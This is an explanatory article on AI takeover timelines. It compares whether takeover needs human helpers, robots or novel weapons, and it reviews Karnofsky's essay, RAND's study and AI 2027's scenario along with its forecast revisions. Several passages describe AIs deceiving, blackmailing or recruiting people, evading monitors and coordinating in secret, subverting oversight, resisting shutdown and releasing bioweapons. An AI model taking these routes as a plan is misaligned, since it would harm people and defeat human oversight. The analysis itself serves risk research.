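# AI takeover timelines if people, rather than robots or new weapons, do the physical work

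## What has to exist before an AI takeover is possible

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control over humanity's future and people cannot take it back. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised versions of this worry in the early decades of computing, and recent progress in AI has revived it.

How soon an AI takeover could happen depends partly on when AI systems could get physical work done. Seizing and keeping power requires someone or something to repair power lines, guard buildings, move equipment and build whatever the plan calls for. AI systems are software running on chips in data centres, and without bodies they can't do this work directly.

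An AI trying to take over might persuade, pay or force people to do the physical work, operate robots, or invent a weapon so powerful that little physical work remains. These routes imply different takeover dates. Someone who thinks robots are indispensable will watch progress in robotics, while how AI handles office work matters more to someone who thinks people would serve just as well.

### Misaligned AI

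Writers on AI takeover usually have a *misaligned* AI in mind, one whose goals conflict with what its developers, users or society intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.), a survey of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, defines the word in roughly this way and adds that such a system might give false information, conceal what it does or resist being shut down.

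That definition covers mild cases as well as alarming ones. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt reserves the term for AIs that go egregiously against their developer's intentions and that no other group of people controls. The second condition excludes a coup in which a general or a company uses obedient AI to seize power, because people would still be in charge afterward.

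Misalignment does not require consciousness or hatred. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how a system might pursue extra resources, continued operation and freedom of action because they can help it complete its task, even if they are not its final goals. Whether a given system would do so depends on how it works and what constrains it.

### Takeover, extinction and self-sufficiency

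People discussing AI risk often conflate three outcomes that have different requirements: AI gains control, every human dies, and AI becomes able to sustain itself without people.

The closest term to takeover in the *International AI Safety Report* is *loss of control*, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. A takeover is the case where regaining it is impossible. The report also distinguishes active loss of control, where AI systems undermine human authority, from a passive kind, where people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens. A date for takeover makes most sense for the active kind, since gradual delegation needs no takeover attempt and has no obvious starting day.

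People could survive a takeover. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), an irreversible loss of control will not always end in extinction, and could instead leave humanity marginal or living under a dystopia. Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs did take over, extinction would be about 25% likely and the expected death toll would be about half of the people then living. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and one reader who accepted the structure of the argument replied with far more pessimistic numbers, so the figures are weak evidence. His reasoning is more useful. He argues that keeping people alive would barely slow an AI with total power, perhaps delaying its industrial expansion by less than a month, so even a slight motive to spare them could be enough. He adds that killing fewer people during the takeover itself may help an AI keep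 human allies for a transitional period.

Killing everyone is harder. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the think tank RAND, describes how a small team examined whether AI could do it with nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. Firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team concluded that extinction would be very hard, but not impossible, to bring about. An AI would need to aim for extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating without human support.

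The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats to humanity's survival, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that RAND had set the wrong threshold. Conquerors seldom kill everyone, and an AI that had gained control could cause extinction afterwards, by any means and at any pace. The Observatory's example is the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and led the whole country to surrender. The argument seems right about control, and the example is evidence that conquest can take few deaths. But Germany had an army in the Netherlands at the time, so the example leaves open how many people are needed to carry out a conquest.

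The remaining outcome is *self-sufficient AI*, meaning AI systems with enough physical infrastructure to keep running and multiplying if every human died. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposed it in January 2026 as a clearer forecasting target than "artificial general intelligence", a term so vague that some people apply it to existing systems. Cotra points out that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before killing everyone, or they would not survive either. RAND's list suggests that even an AI indifferent to its own survival would need much the same self-sufficiency, because it would have to keep operating after society collapsed in order to reach the survivors.

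Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it securely while still depending on people for key physical tasks. If so, takeover may become possible well before AI could do without people.

### Three candidate milestones

An *enabling milestone* is a capability or resource that has to exist before a takeover attempt could succeed. But an AI with every skill on the list could still lose to alert defenders, or to other AIs working for people.

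The least exotic candidate is a *competent remote worker*, an AI that can do whatever a skilled person can do from a computer with an internet connection. Holden Karnofsky uses nearly this definition in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). A skilled person at a desk can earn money, write software, break into a badly secured server, rent a warehouse and hire a contractor to fill it. The AI would supply the planning, money and persuasion, and would rely on *human helpers*, people who do physical or institutional work for an AI, knowingly or not, willingly or under pressure. Karnofsky briefly answers the objection that AIs lack bodies by saying that they could recruit allies, make money, and operate existing robots and military equipment remotely.

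Bengio and colleagues give this view some indirect support. They list seven capabilities that researchers consider relevant to losing control of an AI: autonomous planning and action, deception, inferring what other people believe, awareness of its own situation, evading oversight, persuasion, and copying itself. An AI could exercise all seven through a network connection. But the list is only a selection, and experts disagree about what combination or level would be sufficient. An AI that relies on human helpers also runs the risk that they will refuse, make mistakes or go to the police.

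*General-purpose robots*, which can do most manual tasks people do, even in unfamiliar places and with unfamiliar objects, would remove that drawback. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) describes robots as the arms and legs of a body whose brain could be AI, and singles out high mobility and dexterous manipulation as the features that would make the combination dangerous. Millions of robots are already in use, but that count includes drones, autonomous cars and household machines, which cannot do jobs such as rewiring a substation. General-purpose robots would not need to be persuaded to work, and they would still be available if people were not. Before an AI could rely on them, however, factories would have to produce a great many, and owners would have to put them to work in useful places.

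The third candidate is *superhuman science*, theoretical or experimental research by AI that surpasses the work of the best human scientists. It could lead to a *novel weapon*, a decisive weapon that has yet to be invented. Karnofsky treats this as the standard account and associates it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined an AI developing weaponry that is quick and cheap to build yet strong enough to overpower human militaries. Nanotechnology is a common example. An AI with such a weapon would need neither a large workforce nor an army of machines. It would still need some people or machines to build the weapon, so this route only partly avoids the problem of physical work. Nuclear missiles and existing pathogens don't count as novel weapons here, because using them requires access but no new science.

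RAND's extinction study, as summarised in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), found that an AI would need either human assistance or generally capable robots to act physically. The Existential Risk Observatory objected that RAND nonetheless assumed a pathogen attack would require capable robots to be widespread, when an AI might hire people instead. The two sides may disagree largely because they are considering different outcomes. Hired people could help with a takeover, or even help start a pandemic, but an AI could not rely on them to finish an extinction because they would be killed too.

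### Why the definition moves the date

In a later 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition "can easily double or triple your median forecast". For example, a somewhat stricter definition that adds three years would double a median forecast of three years but lengthen one of 50 years by only 6%.

Cotra's definition of fully automated AI research leaves some room for human contributions. Research meets it if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. Cotra admits that the 25% is arbitrary and sets out three less arbitrary points on the same scale. AIs reach *adequacy* when they can make any progress at all without people. They reach *parity* when removing them from a field would slow it more than removing the people would,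 and *supremacy* when removing the people would speed the work up.

Farming shows why adequacy is hard to reach. Cotra guesses that yields would fall by well over 90% without modern machinery. But without people they would fall by 100%, because tractors and harvesters would sit idle. By this measure, agriculture has not reached adequacy after centuries of mechanisation.

The field a milestone covers matters as much as its threshold. Cotra applies the scale separately to AI research and to AI production, by which she means the whole chain of chips, factories, factory equipment and power plants. This gives six milestones, and a careless forecaster could describe any of them as the moment when AI can build AI. An AI could in principle do research without physical work, but producing chips and electricity takes mining, construction and repair. A forecast for production therefore includes a forecast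 for physical automation, even if the forecaster doesn't mention robots.

### Reading a forecast

A careful forecast of this kind spreads probability over a range of dates. The *median* is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, though they may think it quite unlikely to happen in that particular year. The *interquartile range* runs from the date by which the event has a 25% chance of having happened to the date by which it has a 75% chance. Half of the probability lies inside this range, and the quarter that lies after it includes any chance that the event never happens.

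Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance within three years, 50% within six and 75% within fifteen. The median is six years and the interquartile range is three to fifteen. The range extends much further above the median than below it, as is often the case in AI forecasts. One explanation, given in a discussion on the blog of the AI Futures Project, which models AI timelines, is that computing power and the research workforce will grow more slowly in later years. Progress in the slow scenarios would therefore take longer, spreading the uncertainty over more years.

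When a takeover has several requirements, its median date can be later than the median for any one of them. Suppose that competent remote workers and general-purpose robots each have a median ten years away, and that the two are independent. The chance that both exist by then is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, so a takeover that needs both has a median later than ten years. The two are probably linked, since better AI should help with robotics, and that would shrink the effect. Dropping robots from the list of requirements can only bring the date forward or leave it unchanged.

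### What "possible" leaves open

A claim that takeover will be possible by a certain date is only a claim that AI will have the means by then. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: AI systems must have sufficient capabilities, they must have a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must deploy them where they have or can gain the access and opportunity to do harm. An AI capable of takeover might never attempt it, because it doesn't want power or because it expects to be caught. An AI might also try before it is capable, and fail. Karnofsky sets motive aside for the sake of argument, and Vermeer's team asked only whether an attempt could succeed, so neither supports an estimate of how likely takeover is.

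In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities relevant to loss of control, but at levels too low to enable it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) repeated that judgement in September. According to the article, AI is still far too weak at making long-range plans without help, concealing what it does, escaping supervision, getting into real-world systems and stopping people from switching it off. The article also reported recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. Some experts think AI will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

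Cotra expects the robots and new weapons to arrive, but argues that developers should put safeguards in place before an AI population is obviously self-sufficient. An AI that still needed people to run its power stations might already be able to take control of those people.

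## Karnofsky's 2022 argument: human-level remote workers with human allies

Holden Karnofsky wrote his 2022 essay to supplement an older argument about AI takeover, in which an AI far more intelligent than people wins by inventing something they can't counter. He argued that AIs no more intelligent than people could also win if there were enough of them and they had people to act for them.

### Winning by invention

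Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made a version of the older argument in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He argued that a fast-thinking AI would look for something faster than human hands to carry out its orders, in reply to the objection that those hands would limit how fast it could affect the world. He estimated that physics allows a brain to run a million times faster than ours. At that speed, a mind would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds and would have more than 19,000 years to think while it waited a week for a delivery.

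Yudkowsky thought the AI would use that time to find *rapid infrastructure*, a means of acting on the world quickly and on a large scale. His example was molecular nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things, including copies of themselves, from individual atoms. In his scenario, the AI learns to design proteins for particular jobs, orders the ingredients from commercial laboratories, and pays, blackmails or fools someone into mixing them. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which builds a better one, and so on. He guessed that this might take about a week. He also warned that each added detail makes a story less probable, and that he had only imagined this one.

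Even in this version, a person does the first physical job. But that job is a single errand, and finding someone to do it would hardly affect the date of takeover, which depends on when AI achieves superhuman science.

Intelligence alone probably could not take an AI that far. In *For FAI*, an online discussion of whether nanotechnology is a good example to lead with, a commenter who designs new arrangements of atoms for a living compared the task to assembling Lego by shaking a bin of bricks while blindfolded. Moving single atoms means overcoming strong bonds, and the equations that describe atoms become much harder to solve as the number of atoms grows. The commenter allowed that a superhuman intelligence might manage it. This is one person's opinion, though an informed one.

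Nick Bostrom relied less on any particular invention. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's notes on chapter 6 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he listed six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. An AI has a superpower only if it is substantially better at that task than the rest of civilisation combined. In his scenario, the AI improves itself, prepares in secret and then acts openly. In a passage quoted in a 2020 blog post on the book, Bostrom thought the conclusion held even without knowing the AI's detailed means, as long as the AI had no intellectual equals and people had not arranged effective safeguards.

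The reading group's notes also quote an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had compared the gap between a supercomputer and a person to that between a person and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

Karnofsky's essay is about a case that Yudkowsky's chapter considers only briefly, in which AI is weaker and there are many AIs at the level of human geniuses. Yudkowsky compared this case to a conflict between nations, with an AI tribe and a human tribe. He wrote that the AIs might win by force or come to dominate the economy. But he set the case aside because he doubted that AI would advance all the way from amoeba to village idiot and then stop at genius.

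### Karnofsky's argument, step by step

Karnofsky's argument in Cold Takes starts with a single AI system, a competent remote worker, which he supposes will arrive around 2036. He took the date and the technical figures from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on *biological anchors*. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and other biological processes to estimate how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI, and then when developers could afford that much.

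Training such a system costs far more than running it. Karnofsky compares this to Windows, which was expensive for Microsoft to develop but is cheap for customers to run. He estimates that whoever trains the first human-level AI will therefore have enough hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces (including reserves), and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

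The copies could then earn money, since some might be as good as highly paid scientists, engineers or traders. They could spend the money on hardware to run more copies, and look for ways to run more on the hardware they already had. Karnofsky thinks the population could quickly reach billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.

Karnofsky expects AIs to recruit human allies for physical work by deceiving them, threatening them or making them genuine promises. The allies could also own property and rent servers. He expects businesses to give AIs access to robots and weapons because using AI is profitable, so AIs might gain some physical power without recruiting anyone.

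To make this seem less strange, Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and about AIs without bodies for the same reason. The comparison shows that people can have a great deal of influence through the internet. But the people on the other planet would need someone on Earth to do the physical work, so the thought experiment depends on human allies as much as the argument it illustrates does.

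### The copy calculation

Computing for AI is usually measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computing used for training would therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds. It could instead run 317 million copies for a year, or 3.8 billion for a month.

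The number of copies that could run at once depends on how fast the hardware is. If training took a year, the same machines could run 317 million copies. If it took three months, the machines must have been four times as fast and could run nearly 1.3 billion.

Karnofsky puts the world's working-age population at about 5 billion, so 317 million AI copies would equal roughly 6% of it. This headcount understates their labour, because software can run around the clock. A copy that runs all year works about 8,770 hours, compared with perhaps 2,000 for a full-time employee. If each copy worked at human speed, 317 million of them would work as many hours as about 1.4 billion full-time employees.

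Both inputs are guesses. Karnofsky's running cost is about a tenth of the report's central estimate, and his training budget is about ten times what the report expected to be available in 2036. The result changes a good deal with other choices:

| Assumptions | Training (FLOP) | Running one copy (FLOP per second) | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's figures | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 317 million |
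| Running costs ten times more | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
| Running costs ten times more, training ten times less | 10²⁹ | 10¹⁵ | 3.2 million |
| Training costs 1,000 times less, running the same | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁴ | 317,000 |
| Both cost 1,000 times less | 10²⁷ | 10¹¹ | 317 million |

Money is a further constraint. In 2021 a dollar bought roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost $10 trillion, about a tenth of the world's annual output. If the price of computing halved every two and a half to four years, the same run would cost between $160 billion and $740 billion in 2036. A government would probably want some influence over a project of that size.

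The forecast behind the 2036 date has since proved too slow. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, judges that Cotra's premises were impressively correct but her conclusion was about twenty years too late. Her report's forecast centred on the 2050s, while by early 2026 most of the dates under discussion fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Karnofsky chose 2036 as a fairly early date, but it is now near the middle of that range.

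The biggest error seems to have been in *algorithmic progress*, the improvements in method that let developers reach a given performance with less computing. In Cotra's report, the computing required halves every two to three years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, also from February 2026, collects three later estimates, equivalent to halving times of about eight, six and seven and a half months. At eight months per halving, a thousandfold reduction takes less than seven years, compared with 20 to 30 at Cotra's rate. The three estimates don't all measure the same thing. One concerns the computing needed for training, for example, and another is based on prices for using models, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

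If training takes less compute, the first human-level AI arrives sooner, but there may be fewer copies of it. If training takes 1,000 times less compute and running a copy takes the same amount as before, there would be 317,000 copies at the start. The number stays at 317 million only if running a copy also takes 1,000 times less compute. Conversely, Karnofsky wrote that assuming a later date would only make his numbers larger.

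Language models allow a rough check that doesn't rely on comparisons with brains. They read and write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. As a rule of thumb, the computation used to train a model on a body of text could also produce about as much new text, give or take a factor of ten. Suppose that a model trains on 30 trillion tokens and that a copy doing one person's job produces ten tokens a second around the clock, or 316 million a year. The training computation could then run about 95,000 copies for a year, a workforce the size of a large company's but far smaller than a large country's.

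These inputs are illustrative, and the answer may be too low. Models now generate much of their own practice material during training, so a given training budget represents more output, and a developer may own far more hardware than it uses for one training run. Still, growing from 95,000 copies to 317 million takes almost twelve doublings. If the cost of running a copy halved every eight months and nothing else changed, that would take nearly eight years. Reinvested earnings could make it much faster, but the argument would then depend on how quickly AIs can make money and buy chips, rather than on an enormous starting population.

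### From numbers to power

Karnofsky responds to the hope that rival AIs would keep each other in check by arguing that only the total number and resources of AIs and humans matter. Davis's doubt about intelligence applies to numbers too, since a large population isn't automatically powerful.

A company that acquired 300 million new employees in a year would struggle to use them, because someone would have to divide up the work, check it and stop people from duplicating it. AIs might manage this better than a human firm, and research splits into separate projects fairly easily. But a new product also needs prototypes, suppliers, trials and often a regulator's approval, and those steps would not go 300 million times faster. Income would not grow in line with headcount either. One excellent AI trader might make a fortune, but a hundred million of them would be competing for the same good trades.

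But a takeover may not need hundreds of millions of copies, especially if people give AIs power for their own reasons. Suppose that before 2036 the United States and China both come to believe that the first human-level AI will decide the balance of power between them. Each government would have reason to pay for the training, guard the site against spies and sabotage, and put the AI to work on weapons and surveillance. If the AI were misaligned, it would already have protection and military access without having recruited anyone.

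The same rivalry would make the AI's position less secure, because a competitor might attack the project before it was finished or catch up soon afterwards. A lead of six months to two years leaves little time to turn research into factories and equipment. Karnofsky says little about the politics of the years before 2036, though they could matter more to the outcome than the exact number of copies.

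Recruited allies bring other difficulties. Political and military leaders have usually won loyalty partly in person, and an AI might not be able to do so through text and video. If it worked through a human figurehead, it would depend on that person's loyalty, and governments could freeze any bank accounts they traced. But many people have held power through figureheads, some for decades, and a language model learns from a vast written record of how people persuade one another. Some users already form strong attachments to chatbots.

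The Spanish conquest of Mexico shows how much local allies can add. Hernán Cortés captured the Aztec capital in 1521 with around a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, especially the Tlaxcalans, who had been fighting the Aztecs for generations. An AI might likewise find factions that wanted its help. But Cortés also had his own soldiers and steel weapons, and smallpox had weakened the Aztecs. An AI relying entirely on recruits would lack these advantages.

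The argument's most important assumption is that the AIs act together. Karnofsky openly asks readers to suppose that people consistently build AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity. Without that assumption, we can infer little from the total number of AIs, because 317 million copies working for thousands of different owners would not be acting together.

Copies of the same model might coordinate well, since they would share training and could predict each other's behaviour, but they wouldn't necessarily share a goal. Two identical AIs that each wanted money for themselves would be rivals, just as two greedy people would. AIs from different developers would have even less in common, although they might form a coalition if each expected to gain from it, as human factions do.

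The AIs would also have to establish trust in each other without being caught. If they plotted by email, their owners could read the messages, or an investigator could pose as another AI and ask about the plan. Companies would probably use AIs to watch other AIs. Very capable AIs might get around such monitoring. But many of the tools that would let one AI verify another's intentions would also help people verify them, so it is hard to assume that AIs would learn to coordinate secretly while people made no progress on oversight.

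### Ordinary weapons and the return of robots

An AI without superhuman science could attempt a takeover without a robot army, using deception alongside drones, cyberattacks and other weapons that already exist or need only modest improvement. The computer worm Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, used such deception. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

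A scenario using these ordinary means might begin with companies taking advice from AI systems they don't fully understand. The advice is good, and firms that switch the systems off fall behind. The AIs recommend more automation, which owners accept because it is profitable and governments accept because their rivals are doing it. After some years, AIs run much of the economy and the armed forces, and people rely on them even to find out what is going on. By then the AIs might win a dull, one-sided conflict with conventional weapons.

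This scenario needs no nanotechnology, and the AIs' helpers are mostly people pursuing their own interests. But it takes years, and it still needs robots, because the AIs intend to get rid of people altogether and so must automate the economy first. That may well be harder than winning the fight. A sceptic can also reply that the danger lies in particular equipment, such as automated weapons and robot factories, which people could keep under human control even if AI became very capable. This reply is reasonable, but competition would push companies and governments to make exceptions.

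Karnofsky's argument in Cold Takes also involves robots. In it, AIs use human allies to gain a secure foothold, then develop advanced weapons, gain control of other people's computer systems and set up robots to manufacture military equipment. He doesn't say how long this would take. If all of these steps are necessary, takeover would have to wait until the machines were built, even after AIs could match a competent remote worker.

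An AI takeover would come much sooner if AIs could win using the soldiers, police and weapons that governments already have. The AIs would need enough people in the right positions to follow their instructions, knowingly or not, and to keep doing so after the takeover.

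## AI 2027: a dated scenario with remote workers first and robots later

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of an AI takeover month by month. The AI gains control through people who trust it, about two years before robots could replace them. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher and Eli Lifland is a highly ranked forecaster. The group drew on trend extrapolation, expert feedback and about 25 tabletop exercises. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee decides how to respond to signs that the leading AI is misaligned. In the "slowdown" ending, people stay in control. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the AI, which eventually takes over.

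When the scenario came out in April 2025, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI, but their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for the first big milestone was 2030, three years after the story reaches it. The authors also thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than they described. The order of events and the gaps between them are therefore more informative than the calendar years.

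### From the remote worker to the robots

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its series of AI models. In March 2027 Agent-3 becomes a *superhuman coder*, meaning it does the work of the best human coder faster, and cheaply enough for OpenBrain to run many copies. The company runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Its algorithms improve only four times as fast as before, because coding is just one part of research.

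In July OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-3 and is still better than the company's typical employee. This chapter, titled "The Cheap Remote Worker", is the closest the story comes to giving a date for the competent remote worker. Agent-4 surpasses every human at AI research in August according to the authors' table of milestones, or in September according to the narrative. By December Agent-5 is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

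The physical build-up begins in 2028. The United States and China set up special economic zones for new factories, where AI plans the work and directs human workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. By late 2029 people are obsolete outside a few niche industries, and they could not resist if the AI turned on them. In mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

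### Control first, independence later

AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their own future. Robots have played almost no part in the scenario by then. Agent-5 could perhaps launch a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it works through ordinary politics. It gives excellent advice, trades favours and makes itself hard to do without. By mid-2028 officials almost always accept its recommendations, and it has completely subverted the systems that monitor it.

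In *AI 2027*, the AI gains control around the end of 2027 and can do without people about two years later, by late 2029. It waits roughly another six months before killing anyone, partly because it is unusually cautious. A short summary on the scenario's website gives the same order. The AI first captures the US government so thoroughly that a shutdown is very unlikely, and releases the bioweapon only once it has enough robots. If takeover means control that people cannot reverse, it happens more than two years before the 2030 chapter that *AI 2027* titles "Takeover".

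Each enabling milestone would give a different date for when takeover becomes possible:

| What takeover is assumed to need | Date in the race ending | Months after the cheap remote worker |
|---|---|---|
| A competent remote worker | July 2027 | 0 |
| Superhuman science | December 2027 (August for AI research alone) | 5 |
| Novel weapons, already built | Around the start of 2029 | About 18 |
| General-purpose robots in mass production | End of 2028 | 17 |
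| Self-sufficient AI | Late 2029 | About 28 |

The first row is the most doubtful, because no AI takes over in July 2027. Agent-3 is misaligned but isn't plotting against anyone, and the AI that does gain control is superintelligent. However, AI 2027 offers some support for an earlier date. It says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, a level that a competent remote worker could reach.

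But the AI doesn't win by lobbying alone. Agent-4 also has to deceive the AIs that monitor it and design a successor that shares its goals, which is a research problem no human has solved. Officials trust Agent-5 partly because its advice is better than anyone else's. The scenario therefore gives more support to the claim that takeover doesn't need robots than to the claim that an AI only as capable as a competent remote worker could do it.

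### How the authors have revised their forecasts

The authors pushed their forecasts back in 2025, then brought them forward in 2026. In July 2025 they delayed their median forecast for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. In December the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo and Lifland work, released the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress. Its first milestone is the *automated coder*, which exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In Cotra's terms, this is parity in coding.

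A later milestone is *top-expert-dominating AI*, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A competent remote worker probably falls between the two, since it needs a wider range of skills than a coder but doesn't have to match the best expert in every field.

The model originally relied on *time horizons*, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR. An AI's time horizon is the length of coding task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The model estimates how much *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an AI needs to reach the time horizon of an automated coder, and when developers will have that much.

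The forecast date for the automated coder depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that this one parameter, out of 33, could move the date from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has eight parameters, and its date of about 2032 is for the near-complete automation of AI research, so it isn't directly comparable with dates for the automated coder.

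In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Both also moved their medians for top-expert-dominating AI about a year and a half earlier. Newly tested models had continued the fast trend of the previous two years. Kokotajlo now thought that time horizons were doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5, while Lifland's estimate was 4.5 months.

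Kokotajlo also shortened the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to complete with 80% reliability, from those that take a person three years to those that take one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This threefold cut removes about 1.6 doublings of task length, or just over six months at his new pace. So perhaps a third of the shift in his median came from a changed opinion about what coding automation requires.

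*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the team's next revision, moved the forecasts slightly earlier again and added two ways of estimating when the automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the team prefers, uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially.

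Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is currently 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-2026, this would put the automated coder in spring 2028.

This method is also sensitive to its inputs. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 put their own uplift at about 4. Starting from 4 and doubling every 3.5 months, the wait is nine months. An earlier METR study measured uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought those figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04 and using Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time, the wait is almost four years.

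Kokotajlo finds it striking that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, since he guessed the inputs without working out the results. The agreement is some evidence that the forecast is robust, but he chose all the inputs himself, and the team admits that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. A third forecaster on the team was less confident, giving a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

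In a July interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median for fully automated AI research. *AI 2040*, an AI Futures Project scenario from the same month, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 unless governments intervene. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a prediction, and its governments negotiate severe limits on robot production, so it doesn't give a new date for when robots could replace people in an unrestrained race.

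### The revisions are about thinking, not robots

The milestones in these updates are all cognitive. The AI Futures Project says its model doesn't account for AI automating hardware research or greatly speeding up chip production. Lifland allows for these by shortening the time between the automated coder and later milestones, but the adjusted forecast still doesn't estimate when there will be enough robots. The forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowdown.

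The team estimates that real progress is running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Stretching the whole scenario by the same amount would move the loss of control from December 2027 to late 2028, and the point at which people become obsolete from late 2029 to mid-2031. The gap between the two events would grow from about two years to two and a half. But the estimate is based on things like computing power and coding uplift, so it is only weak evidence of how quickly anyone could build robots.

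How much the revisions move the robot date depends on what limits robot production. In the scenario, superintelligence designs the robots and manages the factories, so if it arrives a year earlier, the robots do too. If robots depend more on factories, suppliers and testing, they would arrive at about the same time even if superintelligence came earlier, and faster AI progress would widen the gap between the two.

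### Could the robots arrive that quickly?

In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives the strongest reason to doubt the speed of the robot build-up. He thinks today's humanoid robots aren't close to what is needed. Even after someone builds a working prototype, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce between 100 million and a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. He compares this to self-driving cars. Waymo's technology basically works, but he expects it to take years to make most taxis driverless, because companies have to build factories and get regulators' approval.

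The scenario's own numbers also raise a problem. If production doubled every year from a million robots a month at the end of 2028, the zones would make about 17 million robots during 2029. Working around the clock, these could match the hours of roughly 75 million full-time employees, or 1.5% of Karnofsky's figure for the world's working-age population. AI 2027 predicts faster growth than this because the zones trade with the rest of the economy, and its robots may work faster than people. But they would still have to be extraordinarily productive to make everyone else obsolete within a year.

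Reaching a million a month would require a huge increase in output. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. At that rate they would make about a million a year by mid-2028 and then need to increase output twelvefold in around six months. A commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up* guessed from combat aircraft production in the Second World War that a similar effort by people might raise humanoid output tenfold in a year. But the scenario's robots need not all be humanoid, and simpler machines are easier to make.

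AI 2027 argues that superintelligence would do much better than people did in wartime. Robots would help build better factories, which would produce better robots, and governments would waive regulations inside the zones. A modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, and AI 2027 suggests that a fully robotic economy might copy itself at least as quickly. Since some plants and insects can double their numbers in weeks, it suggests that the robotic economy could take far less than a year.

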